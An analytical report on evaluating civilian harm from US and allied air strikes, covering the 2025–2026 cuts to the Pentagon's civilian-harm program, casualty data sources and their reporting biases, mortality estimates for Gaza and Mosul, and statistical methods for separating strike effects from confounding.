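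Military attitudes also affect whether civilian harm is acknowledged. Wes Bryant, who ran civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon until the cuts of 2025, told ProPublica that every command's first response is "No, we didn't kill civilians." He has since become a vocal critic of the department, so he is not neutral. But the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the Pentagon, had earlier also found that military leaders too often dismissed reports of civilian casualties in the battle for Raqqa, Syria.

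An assessment cell draws heavily on US intelligence, which may include the intelligence that made the person a target. This weakness matters particularly for AI. If software wrongly marked a farmer as a fighter and the mark is still in his file, an assessor who consults the file will count him as a fighter, and the software's mistake will go unrecorded. To settle a dispute like the one over the men killed in the 2019 Baghdadi raid, an evaluator needs some evidence of a victim's status that didn't come through the targeting system.

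### Afghanistan, the Action Plan and the Center

The NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan created a Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell in 2008 to keep one consistent record of incidents. In 2011 it expanded the cell into a Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team, which also studied why the incidents happened and suggested changes to tactics. Because the coalition had troops across the country, it could sometimes send people to investigate incidents on the ground, which is rarely possible in a purely aerial campaign.

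Condra and colleagues used the tracking cell's files in their work on Afghanistan, a use the cell's founders may not have planned. They compared areas and periods in which the coalition had killed civilians with others in which it had not. The files gave the date and place of each incident, the number of victims and a few facts about them, which was enough to begin studying revenge.

The practice spread unevenly. Central Command wrote its own rules, including a 2018 policy in which it promised a "uniform, unbiased, and transparent" process. The inspector general audited the command in 2021 and found that staff had followed the procedures for choosing and striking targets but had documented civilian casualties inconsistently. The records might contain errors and omissions, and unless they were complete and timely, the command couldn't assess how the casualties might be affecting its campaign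 plans. No official audit has come much closer to calling for later effects to be measured.

In August 2021 a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, apologised. The strike and the New York Times investigation led to the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* of August 2022, which set out 11 objectives and 133 actions to be completed by the end of September 2025. Teams would describe the civilian surroundings of a target before a strike, "red teams" would challenge the identification of targets, and assessment cells would examine the harm afterwards. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, established in 2023, would collect the data and run the training. In December 2023, Instruction 3000.17 made much of this standing policy.

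Most commands set up cells, but the DoD Inspector General found that only a few had practised using them and that their staff lacked training. Guidance from the Joint Staff also left out the minimum standards that the plan had called for, such as a list of questions every assessment should answer and sources it should consult. This undermines the common standard of proof, "more likely than not", because a cell that searches for an hour may reach a different conclusion from one that searches for a month.

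### Two allied systems

The Dutch bombing of Hawija, in Iraq, shows the risk of a country leaving the inquiry into its own strike to its allies. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the town. The explosives inside went off and wrecked the surrounding district, killing at least 70 civilians. The US-led coalition handled the inquiry, and the Dutch government publicly accepted responsibility only in late 2019, after Dutch journalists had worked out that the aircraft were Dutch. In its January 2025 report, a commission led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager criticised the country's dependence on American information.

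Four years of silence would also distort a study of later effects. Survivors in Hawija knew on the first night that an air force had killed their neighbours, but they couldn't know which one. People take revenge on whoever they hold responsible, so a strike record needs both the date of the strike and the date the public learned who carried it out.

Britain has investigated its own strikes on Islamic State, and the Ministry of Defence accepts that they killed one civilian and killed or injured more than 4,000 fighters. Critics attribute this ratio largely to Britain's demand for near-certain proof of civilian harm, whereas the coalition asked only whether harm was more likely than not. If they are right, an American database could record a civilian casualty from a strike that a British one would record as harming no civilians. Anyone pooling allied strikes has to correct for this difference,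 or British strikes will look safer simply because Britain requires more evidence.

The United States helped found a forum for Western governments to compare such methods. The forum met at NATO headquarters in September 2026, and *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that no American delegation would attend.

### What the inspector general found in 2026

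The inspector general's report of 13 May 2026 (DOWIG-2026-084) is the best account of the current American system. It covers work done from October 2024 to September 2025, with some updates to April 2026, so it mostly describes the system as it was before the Iran war.

In February 2025 the inspectors judged seven of the Action Plan's 11 objectives mostly complete and four partly complete. By July they rated all 11 at risk. No objective was fully complete when the deadline passed in September. (The Joint Staff disputes this for the first objective, which was to set up the plan's steering committee.)

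Some of the trouble began before the new administration. Fourteen or fifteen parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee waited until December 2024, two years into its work, to decide which office was responsible for each action. It then stopped meeting. In February 2025 the Army and the Pentagon's policy office each proposed closing or shrinking the Center. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced no decision, but offices acted as if he had. One command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and duties by March, and an official at another told the inspectors that the command didn't want to spend resources on a program that might soon change.

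For an evaluator, the worst loss is the data management platform, which would have held reports of civilian harm from every command in one standard format. The Army stopped funding it before its planned launch on 1 October 2025. Even with funding, it might not have worked by then. The inspectors describe the platform as on track in one part of their report, but according to an appendix, user tests had found it unusable, with significant problems in how it managed data.

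Two legal duties still apply despite the cuts. One statute requires the department to have and follow a policy on civilian casualties that meets a list of conditions, including uniform standards for recording data. Another requires the defence secretary to operate the Center, and the platform was supposed to supply the tools for three of the Center's nine statutory purposes. The inspectors concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* describes this as a finding of violations, which is a possible reading of the facts but goes beyond the inspectors' wording.

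Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department had obeyed the first law by naming a senior official to take charge and was obeying the second because the Center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The inspectors answered that the official must also develop and oversee the policy, and they left both recommendations open. Colby had promised a review of the Center by the end of January 2026. In a July letter published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), Democratic lawmakers complained that the review was overdue.

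### How many people are left

The inspector general gives no total for the staff losses. The figures come from news organisations and differ partly because the organisations counted different things. The largest is in ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

| Source | What it counts | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|---|
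| ProPublica | The whole program, including some part-time staff after the cuts | Just under 200 | About 24 |
| Fadel and Bowman | Experts at the Pentagon and in commands | More than 150 | About 24 |
| The Intercept | The Center only, including troops and contractors | 40 | 9 |
| ProPublica | Central Command's team | 16 | 1 |
| The Intercept | Central Command's team | 10 | 1 |

An earlier ProPublica article, from March 2026, reported that the Center had roughly 30 people. Leaving out contractors might explain the difference. At Central Command, 16 might be the number of posts and ten the number filled. Both explanations are guesses. The March article also reported that the command had refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign, so "one" may be too low for some months of the war. The lawmakers asked the department for a staffing breakdown by office, role and full-time or part-time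 status.

Even the old team would have been small for the task. Central Command had told Hegseth it needed at least nine people to function. With 300 new targets a day, nine people would have had to handle about 33 each.

### The case for the cuts, and a possible reversal

Hegseth had long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats restricted soldiers too much, and promised an end to what he called "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Army's acting secretary argued in a February 2025 memo that the program was redundant. Other critics have expanded on that argument, saying that the laws of war and the targeting process already protect civilians, and that an extra layer of oversight could make commanders hesitate when they need to adapt quickly.

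The argument has some force against the parts of the program that take place before a strike, since commanders must already take precautions and a red team takes time. It is much weaker against assessment afterward, because nobody can learn who died from a rule about choosing targets, and examining a strike a week later doesn't delay it. Commanders might still become more cautious if they expect a review, but reviews are partly meant to have that effect.

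The commanders wanted to keep the program. In early 2025, Hegseth offered them three options: cut 65% of the staff, keep one small office in Washington, or close everything. Nine chose the first and two rejected all three. ProPublica describes this as every commander rebuffing Hegseth. That is a fair description of their response to closing the program, but nine did accept a deep cut when they had no milder option.

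In April 2026 Colby proposed a smaller program with 70 full-time staff. He wrote that this would be enough for investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. Regional commands would get their teams back, and the Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. Hegseth had not signed the proposal by the end of August, according to Fadel and Bowman.

### An AI assistant for assessments

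The Center built a prototype AI assistant while it was losing most of its staff. The assistant supplied AskSage, the Army's AI platform, with the Center's material on civilian harm so that military staff could analyse data about the civilian surroundings of an operation. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time to produce "civilian assessments" by 97%, according to an unreleased annual report that The Intercept obtained.

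The word "assessments" is ambiguous here. The description fits a tool for understanding who lives near a target during an operation better than one for establishing who died in a strike. Either would be useful, but establishing who died requires judging disputed evidence, while the other task is mostly summarising it. The published result is again about speed and includes no error rate, and an exercise has no real victims against whom to check the answers.

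Software could plausibly help most with the tedious work of matching, by comparing thousands of reports in several languages with thousands of strike records and proposing likely pairs. Evaluators could test it on old cases that investigators had already resolved and count the true matches it missed. If the same platform nominates targets and helps judge the harm, somebody also has to make sure that the harm assessment does not simply reuse the labels from targeting.

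### The official count for 2025

Congress received the Pentagon's annual casualty report in August 2026. The report was not published, but reporters soon obtained it. It attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to US operations in 2025, all from three strikes on Yemen's Houthi movement that April. A strike on the Ras Isa oil port accounts for 80 of the deaths. The figures for 2024 were two deaths and two injuries, according to Dunya News' *US strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians, wounded 243 in 2025* (2026).

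*Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) cites an official who said that another attack, on a detention centre for migrants, killed 68 people. That would leave five deaths for the third strike. The locations are less clear than the death tolls. Associated Press places the strikes at the port and in or near the capital, Sanaa, but the detention centre was in the north-west of the country. A researcher looking for later attacks in the same district would need to resolve this discrepancy.

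The total excludes a great deal:

- Boats. US forces killed more than 120 people in attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific during 2025, by Turse's count. The report records no civilians among them, because the administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists". CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) also notes that the figure leaves these deaths out.
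- Unfinished cases. Another 15 attacks were still under review, so the total may rise.
- Rejected or unreported cases. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counts at least 238 civilians killed in the same campaign.
- The Iran war, including Minab, which began in 2026.

The boats are the clearest warning for AI targeting, because evidence about who was aboard can't change the civilian count if the government has already decided that everyone aboard was an enemy. The findings also came too late for even a one-year follow-up, since the report appeared sixteen months after the strikes. Official findings can support a study after a war, but a commander who wants to adjust a program's decision threshold during the war will need provisional estimates with stated uncertainty.

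### What the records offer an evaluator

A completed assessment can give the date and place of a strike, the number of dead and injured, and sometimes their age and sex. An evaluator can link assessments to strike records, sort the strikes by whether they harmed civilians, and look at what followed each kind.

Cells examine strikes that somebody has complained about, but they don't check the thousands of others to confirm that nobody died. Strikes with "no recorded harm" therefore include both harmless strikes and strikes whose harm was missed. Suppose that 30 of 100 strikes kill civilians and are followed by an average of six attacks each, while the other 70 are followed by an average of four. The true difference is two attacks. If the cell finds only ten of the 30, and those ten are typical, the remaining 90 strikes are followed by an average of about 4.4 attacks, and the difference appears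 to be only about 1.6.

But the ten may not be typical. Cells are more likely to hear about deaths that make the news, and news coverage spreads anger. Suppose the average is still six attacks, but each of the ten publicised strikes is followed by eight and each of the 20 obscure ones by five. The recorded difference is then about 3.8, nearly twice the true one. Missing cases can therefore make the estimate too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the records alone.

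One remedy is to investigate a random sample of strikes as thoroughly as if someone had complained about them. Two per cent of the Iran campaign would be about 270 strikes, a heavy load for two dozen people but possible for the program at its former size. The sample would show roughly how much harm the ordinary process misses. If it included enough strikes nominated by software and enough others, it would also show whether the process misses more harm from one kind of strike.

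Nobody assigned the cells to track the later effects of strikes, so they had no reason to return to a village after six months and ask whether the dead man's brothers had left home or whether people still reported roadside bombs. Military officials believe such effects matter. They warned the inspector general that cutting the program would risk "increased local resistance", propaganda for adversaries and longer wars. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024), which the Pentagon commissioned, likewise argues that reducing harm deprives enemies of material for their information campaigns. These are the judgements of experienced people, but nobody has supported them with measurements. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department set goals and measures for the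 Action Plan's effects, but the department declined.

A finding of harm also doesn't show what the targeting software contributed. To show that, the strike record would have to preserve the system's output from before the strike, including any score and the threshold in force, and any changes an analyst made. Verbal descriptions of certainty are a poor substitute because the commands have no common scale for them. The inspector general criticised the Joint Staff for failing to define how certain a commander must be that a target is what it appears to be. The Joint Staff replied that the Action Plan had asked it only to standardise the vocabulary. In the meantime, a researcher comparing mistakes at two headquarters can't tell whether "high confidence" at one means the same as "moderate" at the other.

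## Counting later attacks and deaths, and correcting the counts

Once an evaluator knows which strikes killed civilians, they need to count the attacks that followed and record where and on what day each one happened and how many people died in it. Every figure depends on someone noticing an attack and telling someone else, and a strike can change both who is around to notice and whom they can tell.

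### The main sources

Soldiers keep the most detailed record of attacks on themselves. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US and allied units reported each "significant activity" (SIGACT), from a roadside bomb to a burst of rifle fire, and the reports went into a database called CIDNE (Combined Information Data Network Exchange). Each entry gives the date, the type of attack and a grid reference. *Spatiotemporal Causal Inference with Arbitrary Spillover and Carryover Effects* (Mukaigawara, Imai and colleagues, 2025) uses declassified CIDNE data on Iraq and describes the locations as typically precise to ten metres. Such logs cover violence away from soldiers much less well, such as a militia's murder of a suspected informer. An air campaign without ground patrols produces no such log for the districts it bombs.

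Outside the military, teams of coders build lists of events, mostly from news reports. ACLED, which tracked Iran's attacks in the 2026 war, includes political violence whether or not anyone died. It generally counts everything the same two sides do in one place on one day as a single event, so twenty missiles landing on a base in a day would count the same as one. The Georeferenced Event Dataset of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, in Sweden, includes only events that killed at least one person, in conflicts that have killed at least 25 people in some year. A bomb that soldiers defuse should therefore appear in the military log and may appear in ACLED, but it can't appear in Uppsala's data.

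Iraq Body Count lists civilians who have died violently in Iraq since 2003, whoever killed them. Its staff work from news reports and add figures from morgues, hospitals and officials. Airwars collects local claims that strikes harmed civilians and grades how well the evidence supports each one. In a household survey, interviewers visit a random sample of homes and ask who lived there and who has died. Analysts can also use satellite images to see what stood where a bomb hit.

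| Source | What qualifies | Place | Time | Typical omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGACTS and CIDNE | Attacks that troops report | Grid reference, often to ten metres | Day or better | Violence away from troops |
| ACLED | Political violence, with or without deaths | Usually a town or village, with a precision code | Usually the day, with a precision code | Small attacks where few reporters work |
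| Uppsala | Events with at least one death | From a village up to a whole province, with a precision code | From a day to a month or more, with a precision code | Attacks that killed nobody |
| Iraq Body Count | Violent deaths of civilians | Town or district, sometimes only the province | Day, or month for morgue totals | Deaths that no reporter or morgue noted |
| Airwars | Public claims of civilian harm | Often a neighbourhood, sometimes a building | Usually the day | Harm that nobody made public |
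| Household surveys | Deaths that relatives report | Usually where the household lived | Often only the month | Households with no survivors |
| Satellite imagery | Visible buildings and damage | Metres | The gap between two usable images | People |

*Online Supporting Evidence for "Who Takes the Blame"*, the appendix to a study of Iraq by Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro, covers 104 districts over 264 weeks. The average district had about seven recorded attacks (SIGACTs) a week, but only one recorded incident every 20 weeks in which the US-led Coalition killed civilians. Missing one of those incidents therefore distorts a comparison far more than missing one attack.

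### Errors of place and number

For *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data* (2015), the political scientist Nils Weidmann checked news-based data against the military's own log, SIGACTS. He matched 1,077 lethal clashes between the Taliban and the Coalition that appeared both in SIGACTS and in an early version of Uppsala's Afghan data, which drew only on news reports. According to his summary in Good Authority, a political science site, only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 km of the true one. The errors were larger in thinly populated areas, where fewer people see an attack, and smaller for roadside bombs than for gunfights. The two sources agreed on casualties about half the time, and the news reports did not generally overstate or understate the toll.

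When a study counts attacks within 5 km of each strike, location errors of 15 km move some nearby attacks out of the circle and some distant ones into it, so a true increase near the strike looks smaller than it was. Part of the increase appears in neighbouring districts, where an evaluator could mistake it for displacement. In a fast AI-assisted campaign, a 15 km circle around one attack may also contain dozens of strikes that could have provoked it.

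ACLED and Uppsala mark how precisely each event is located. The imprecisely located events are mostly in remote places. If a targeting program's main contribution is to add rural targets, an evaluator who drops those events would lose the districts where the program made the most difference.

### When a strike changes who can report

Errors that have nothing to do with the strikes make an estimate less certain. Errors that depend on the strikes can create an effect where there is none. The arithmetic is simple:

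recorded attacks = real attacks × reporting rate

A district might have 20 real attacks in the three months before a strike and 20 in the three months after. If the press reports 60% of the attacks in both periods, the record has 12 before and 12 after, and correctly shows no change. But if the strike brings down the phone mast and the only local reporter leaves, the reporting rate might fall to 30%. The record then has 12 and 6, and the strike appears to have halved the violence. If deaths from the strike instead attract foreign journalists and the rate rises to 90%, the record has 12 and 18, and the strike appears to have increased the violence by half.

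The problem is milder when the share of attacks recorded stays constant. If attacks rise from 20 to 30 and 60% are recorded in both periods, the counts are 12 and 18. The percentage increase is right, but the counts rise by six attacks instead of ten.

The best-known test of this problem concerns mobile phones. Researchers had found more violence in parts of Africa with phone coverage. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2016) examined whether phones caused violence or just made it more likely to be reported. He took a military dataset containing almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan and checked which ones had reached the international news. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to have been reported. He then estimated the effect of phone coverage on violence. He found an increase with the news-based data and, according to his summary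 for the journal, no effect with the military data. The article itself is a little more cautious and attributes the apparent effect "partly" to reporting.

Weidmann also proposed a check for wars with no military log to compare. An attack that kills 20 people makes the news whether or not anyone nearby has a phone, so an apparent effect that comes from reporting should shrink as the researcher restricts the count to deadlier attacks. When he applied the check to the African study, the effect shrank. Hollenbach and Pierskalla, who wrote that study, replied in *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017). Using a newer release of the Uppsala data, they found that the effect grew with the number of deaths, the opposite of what reporting bias would produce. The African question is still unsettled, but the Afghan result is more certain because Weidmann could see the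 attacks that the news had missed.

The check has an extra weakness for strikes, because a strike that kills a skilled bomb-maker should reduce the deadliest attacks most. A difference between small and large attacks may therefore be a real effect of the strike.

Strikes can disrupt reporting through the health system as well as through phone coverage. UN Women's *The cost of war in Gaza on women and girls* (2026) reports that the collapse of the health system there severely disrupted the registration of deaths and led to widespread under-recording. A hospital under bombardment may stop sending in its counts just as deaths increase.

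Military logs can err in the same direction. If an army pulls back its patrols after a strike, insurgents have fewer soldiers to attack, and fewer soldiers are there to write reports. AI software could also distort the counts by sending more drones over districts where it has flagged many targets. The drones would see more attacks there, so those districts would look more violent than ones that nobody was watching. An evaluator would need to know how many hours of surveillance each district received.

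A government may also deliberately leave deaths unreported. Gibilisco and Steinberg, in *Strategic Reporting*, model a government that decides whether to admit killing non-combatants, knowing that an outside group may investigate. If the chance of an investigation affects what the government admits, its figures for two districts aren't comparable when monitors can work in only one of them.

Researchers can test for some of this. In the appendix to their study, Condra and Shapiro tested whether Iraq Body Count's information got worse in more violent weeks, for instance whether a larger share of incidents had no known perpetrator. The relationship was weak, and it nearly disappeared after they allowed for lasting differences between districts. This is reassuring about the incidents that were recorded, but the test can't show whether violence kept others from being recorded at all.

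### Iraqi air strikes measured two ways

Estimates of civilian harm can differ several-fold depending on the source. Mukaigawara and colleagues tried to establish which of 3,159 air strikes in a US Air Force log had harmed civilians. The strikes took place in Iraq from February 2007 to July 2008, the most intense period of the fighting.

They first searched for casualties by comparing the strikes with Iraq Body Count's records and newspaper reports. They could link only 112 strikes, or 3.5%, to civilian casualties.

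At least two coders also located each strike's intended target on old satellite images, using a program built for the purpose, and drew the bomb's estimated blast radius around it. They sorted the targets into eight categories, including residential compounds, farms, roads and unpopulated ground. Compounds and settlements counted as civilian, while roads and unpopulated ground counted as military because strikes there had typically aimed at moving bands of insurgents. More than 15% of the targets, in at least 470 strikes, were civilian structures.

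These figures don't show that the casualty reports missed three-quarters of the harm. A bomb on an empty house counts as civilian in the imagery but causes no casualties. If a bomb on a road kills a family in a passing car, the strike counts as military in the imagery, and the deaths appear among the casualties only if somebody reports them. Imagery of a roof also can't show whether the house was full of insurgents. If all 112 strikes with reported casualties hit civilian structures, some 360 others hit such structures without any reported casualties. If none did, nearly 590 strikes either hit a civilian structure or had reported civilian casualties.

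Mukaigawara and colleagues blame chronic under-reporting for the low casualty figure. They therefore used the imagery in their main analysis and repeated it with the casualty reports. The imagery is better suited to studying how people react to losing their homes than to studying revenge, because a house where six people died looks the same in it as one whose owners had fled.

Evaluators could apply the same method to AI-selected strikes, using computer vision for much of the sorting. As with casualty assessments, the sorting shouldn't rely on the model that proposed the targets.

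### Estimating the deaths on no list

Careful lists of the dead nearly always miss some deaths. Håvard Hegre, a researcher at the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, says this is because the most reliable sources count only deaths they are certain about. Researchers can still use two incomplete lists to estimate how many deaths are on neither, with a method called capture-recapture that was first used on wild animals.

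Say that list A has the names of 200 people killed in a city, list B has 150, and 60 names are on both. List B therefore contains 30% of the people on list A. If it also contains 30% of everyone who died, its 150 names are 30% of the total, and the total is 500:

200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Together the lists name 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different people, so an estimated 210 of the dead are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on list A makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on list B. Suppose list A comes from a hospital whose staff tell bereaved families how to register with list B. The overlap might then be 100 instead of 60, and the formula would give 300 deaths although 500 people had died. If the compilers instead divide the city between them, the overlap might be only 30, and the formula would give 1,000 deaths.

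Lists of deaths can be statistically dependent even when their compilers work separately, because some deaths are easier for everyone to find. In this invented example, 500 people die in a town and 500 in the villages around it. Both lists cover the town fairly well and the villages badly.

| | Real deaths | List A | List B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 500 | 350 | 250 | 175 | 500 |
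| Villages | 500 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 500 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 180 | 667 |

An analyst who pools the lists misses a third of the deaths. Estimating deaths in the town and the villages separately gives the right answer, but the village estimate depends on five matching names. If a clerk spells one of them differently and the match fails, that estimate rises from 500 to 625.

The same formula works for attacks. An evaluator with two separately compiled lists of attacks could estimate the real number before and after a strike, and so find out whether the reporting rate had changed.

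### Deaths in Gaza and Mosul

With a third list, researchers can check whether pairs of lists overlap more than they would by chance, and adjust for it. Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, did this for the Gaza war using the health ministry's hospital lists, an online survey run by the ministry, and obituaries on social media. They fitted several statistical models, each with different assumptions about which lists depended on which, and averaged the results. They estimated that 64,260 people died from injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. By that estimate, the ministry had missed 41% of the deaths.

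The result depends on the choice of model. The intervals from the plausible models ranged from 47,457 to 88,332. Two of the three lists came from the ministry.

The most recent large estimate, in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (2026), comes from a household survey rather than from lists. Interviewers working for Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues visited 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. They first wrote down everyone who had lived in each household on 6 October 2023, 9,729 people in total, and any babies born since. They then asked what had happened to each person. Listing the household first made it harder for respondents to add dead relatives from other households. From 393 violent deaths in the sample, Spagat and colleagues estimated 75,200 violent deaths across Gaza up to 5 January 2025, with a 95% interval of 63,600 to 86,800. Women,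 children and people over 64 made up 56% of them. The ministry's figure for the same period was 49,090, about 35% lower.

They also estimated 8,540 non-violent deaths beyond the number expected in peacetime, with an interval of 4,540 to 12,500. This estimate is far below some earlier projections.

The interviewers couldn't enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they used people displaced from those places to represent those who had stayed. Households with no survivors could not appear in the sample. The survey estimated that another 12,200 people were missing, and Spagat and colleagues counted them as alive. These three limitations probably make the toll too low.

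Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Mark Zlochin, an independent researcher, reanalysed the Gaza mortality survey's public data and think it may be unreliable for other reasons. According to a university release, AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, they found that one interview team recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths but visited only a small share of the households. They also argue that location data show the survey departed from its sampling plan, and that families split up by the war may have reported the same death twice.

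Spagat and colleagues had already examined that team. It had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to families with casualties, and its results were the same whether or not a supervisor was present. Without the team's interviews, the estimate falls to 64,100, with an interval of 54,100 to 74,100. That whole range is above the ministry's count, so the team alone can't explain the gap. Dropping one team is a weaker answer to the complaint about sampling, which applies to the other interviews too.

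Other evidence also makes it unlikely that the ministry inflated its figures. The medical charity MSF (2025) surveyed its Gaza staff and their families and found that the ministry's list included most of the violent deaths among them and none of the non-violent ones. MSF's staff are not typical of Gaza's population, but heavy padding wouldn't explain why so many real deaths were on the list, and the two larger studies both suggest that it leaves out deaths.

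An evaluator can carry this uncertainty into later calculations by using a range of totals. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the reported deaths by a reporting rate that varies over a plausible range. The UN's humanitarian office reported 45,541 deaths in Gaza from 7 October 2023 to the end of 2024. The real total would be about 70,000 if 65% of deaths were reported, and about 77,000 if 59% were. The reporting rate may also have changed during the war. Dawn reports that in the first months the ministry counted only bodies that reached hospitals and later added other methods, so a rise in its figures could partly reflect the new methods.

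Survey errors can also depend on the strikes. Lafta, Al-Nuaimi and Burnham (2018), in *Injury and death during the ISIS occupation of Mosul and its liberation*, surveyed 1,202 households in 40 neighbourhoods of the Iraqi city. The households reported 505 violent deaths, 201 of them from air strikes. The interviewers walked from house to house until they had 30 interviews in each neighbourhood, and in two parts of west Mosul they passed 30 empty or destroyed houses. They had also replaced some of the neighbourhoods originally planned for west Mosul with ones that still had inhabitants. The survey therefore probably missed the most deaths where the bombing had been heaviest.

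None of these totals can be used to judge Gospel or Lavender. The Gaza survey didn't ask where people had died, so nobody can connect its deaths to particular strikes, let alone to the software that may have suggested them. The totals are more useful for checking other data. If a list of individual strikes accounts for half the deaths estimated from a good survey, an evaluator knows roughly how many deaths are missing, though not which strikes caused them.

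### The minimum dataset

An evaluation of later effects needs at least the following:

- A strike record for every strike, including those that nobody complained about, with coordinates, the time in one time zone, the weapon, the intended target, the system's output and any human changes to it.
- Every later attack, with its date, place, type, target and deaths, a range for the deaths, and a code for how precise the date and place are.
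- Two lists of attacks from people who don't rely on each other, such as a military log and local news. The evaluator should keep them separate so that the overlap remains visible.
- Civilian casualties and damage to civilian buildings in separate columns, with different codes for "nobody died" and "nobody checked".
- A weekly record for each district of who could report: phone coverage, working hospitals, journalists, patrols and hours of drone surveillance.
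- Population estimates that follow displacement, because ten attacks mean something different in a town that has lost half its people.
- All of this for neighbouring districts as well, from about a year before the first strike until the longest time horizon chosen in advance.

Outside researchers can collect the news, the imagery and some of the information on reporting, but not the strike records or the military's log of attacks. Mukaigawara and colleagues had both for Iraq because the US military had declassified them, and their study appeared 17 years after the last strike it covers.

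## Separating the effect of strikes from the reasons they were ordered

An evaluator with accurate counts of later attacks can still misread them, because armed forces don't choose where to strike at random. Suppose that in the three months after a bombing campaign, the districts the air force struck see 12 attacks each on average, and the other districts see five. The strikes appear to have caused seven attacks per district. But the air force struck those districts because armed groups were already active there. Without any strikes they would have seen 11 attacks each, and the other districts would still have seen five. So the strikes added only one attack per district, and the other six were there anyway:

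12 − 5 = (12 − 11) + (11 − 5)

7 = 1 + 6

Statisticians call this confounding. A third factor, here the strength of the local armed groups, influences both the strikes and the later attacks. Confounding can also hide a success. If the struck districts would have seen 14 attacks each without the strikes, then the strikes prevented two attacks per district, even though these districts are still more than twice as violent as the rest. Collecting data on a thousand more districts would not help, because the analysis would still compare violent places with quiet ones.

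The reasons for a strike can make it seem to cause more or less violence than it did, and often nobody outside the two organisations fighting each other can tell which. Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, give several examples from the US drone campaign in Pakistan. If the CIA strikes because an attack is imminent, the attack will look like a response to the strike. When a group is choosing a new leader, its members travel to meetings, where drones can find them, and carry out fewer attacks until they have finished, so the strikes appear to have reduced the violence. Saeed and Spagat, in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, add that Pakistani intelligence pointed the CIA towards militants it knew had carried out attacks inside Pakistan, so in those cases the violence led to the strike.

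Interviews with fighters don't remove the problem. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) points out that researchers hear from victims who took up arms but rarely from those who considered fighting but stayed home.

AI targeting makes confounding nearly certain, because a program that flags places with suspicious phone traffic and vehicle movements relies on signs that also predict attacks. But the program, unlike an officer, produces a score that can be stored, and an evaluator who has the scores knows at least part of the reason for each strike.

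### Three ways to estimate the missing number

The missing number in the example is the 11 attacks that the struck districts would have had without strikes. Researchers have three main ways to estimate it, and each depends on an assumption that the data can support but not prove.

One way is to follow the same district over time. If the struck districts had ten attacks each before the campaign and 12 after it, they rose by two. If the other districts rose from four to five over the same months, an evaluator can assume that the struck districts would also have risen by one. That gives the missing 11, and an effect of one attack:

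(12 − 10) − (5 − 4) = 1

This calculation is called "difference-in-differences". A common extension, fixed-effects regression, does much the same for many districts and periods at once by removing each district's usual level of violence and each period's general level. Removing a district's usual level also removes the effect of lasting differences between districts, such as mountains or an old feud.

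To estimate the effect of strikes, we need data on unstruck districts as much as on struck ones. Lyall describes Liakhovo, a Russian village that German troops razed in 1941 after partisans destroyed a German convoy. The number of partisan bands in the surrounding region then rose from 39 to 74. The razing may have caused the rise, but to know that we would need the figures for a similar area where the Germans razed nothing.

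The method assumes that both groups of districts would have changed by the same amount without the strikes. This assumption fails if commanders strike where violence has begun to rise. It also fails if they strike after an unusually violent month, because violence tends to return toward its usual level after such a month, with or without a strike.

A second way is matching. For each struck district, the researcher finds an unstruck one with a similar recent history, population and ethnic mix, and uses its later attacks to estimate how many the struck district would have had without the strike. This deals with the problem of violence that was already rising before the strike, provided that it was rising in the matched district too. The researcher has to assume that districts which look alike in the data also had the same unrecorded reasons for a strike, which would be wrong if one of them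 was the subject of a classified tip-off. Matching also tends to leave out the most heavily bombed places, since there may be no unbombed district like them.

The third way uses an outside cause of strikes, which economists call an instrument. Weather is the usual example. If wind grounds drones on some days and has nothing else to do with the war, then comparing what follows calm days with what follows windy days is close to an experiment. The formula is a simple division:

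effect of one strike = change in later attacks ÷ change in number of strikes

Suppose an average of 0.12 strikes occur on calm days and 0.08 on windy days, and an average of 20.2 attacks follow in the week after a calm day and 20.0 in the week after a windy one. Dividing the difference in attacks (0.2) by the difference in strikes (0.04) gives an effect of five additional attacks per strike.

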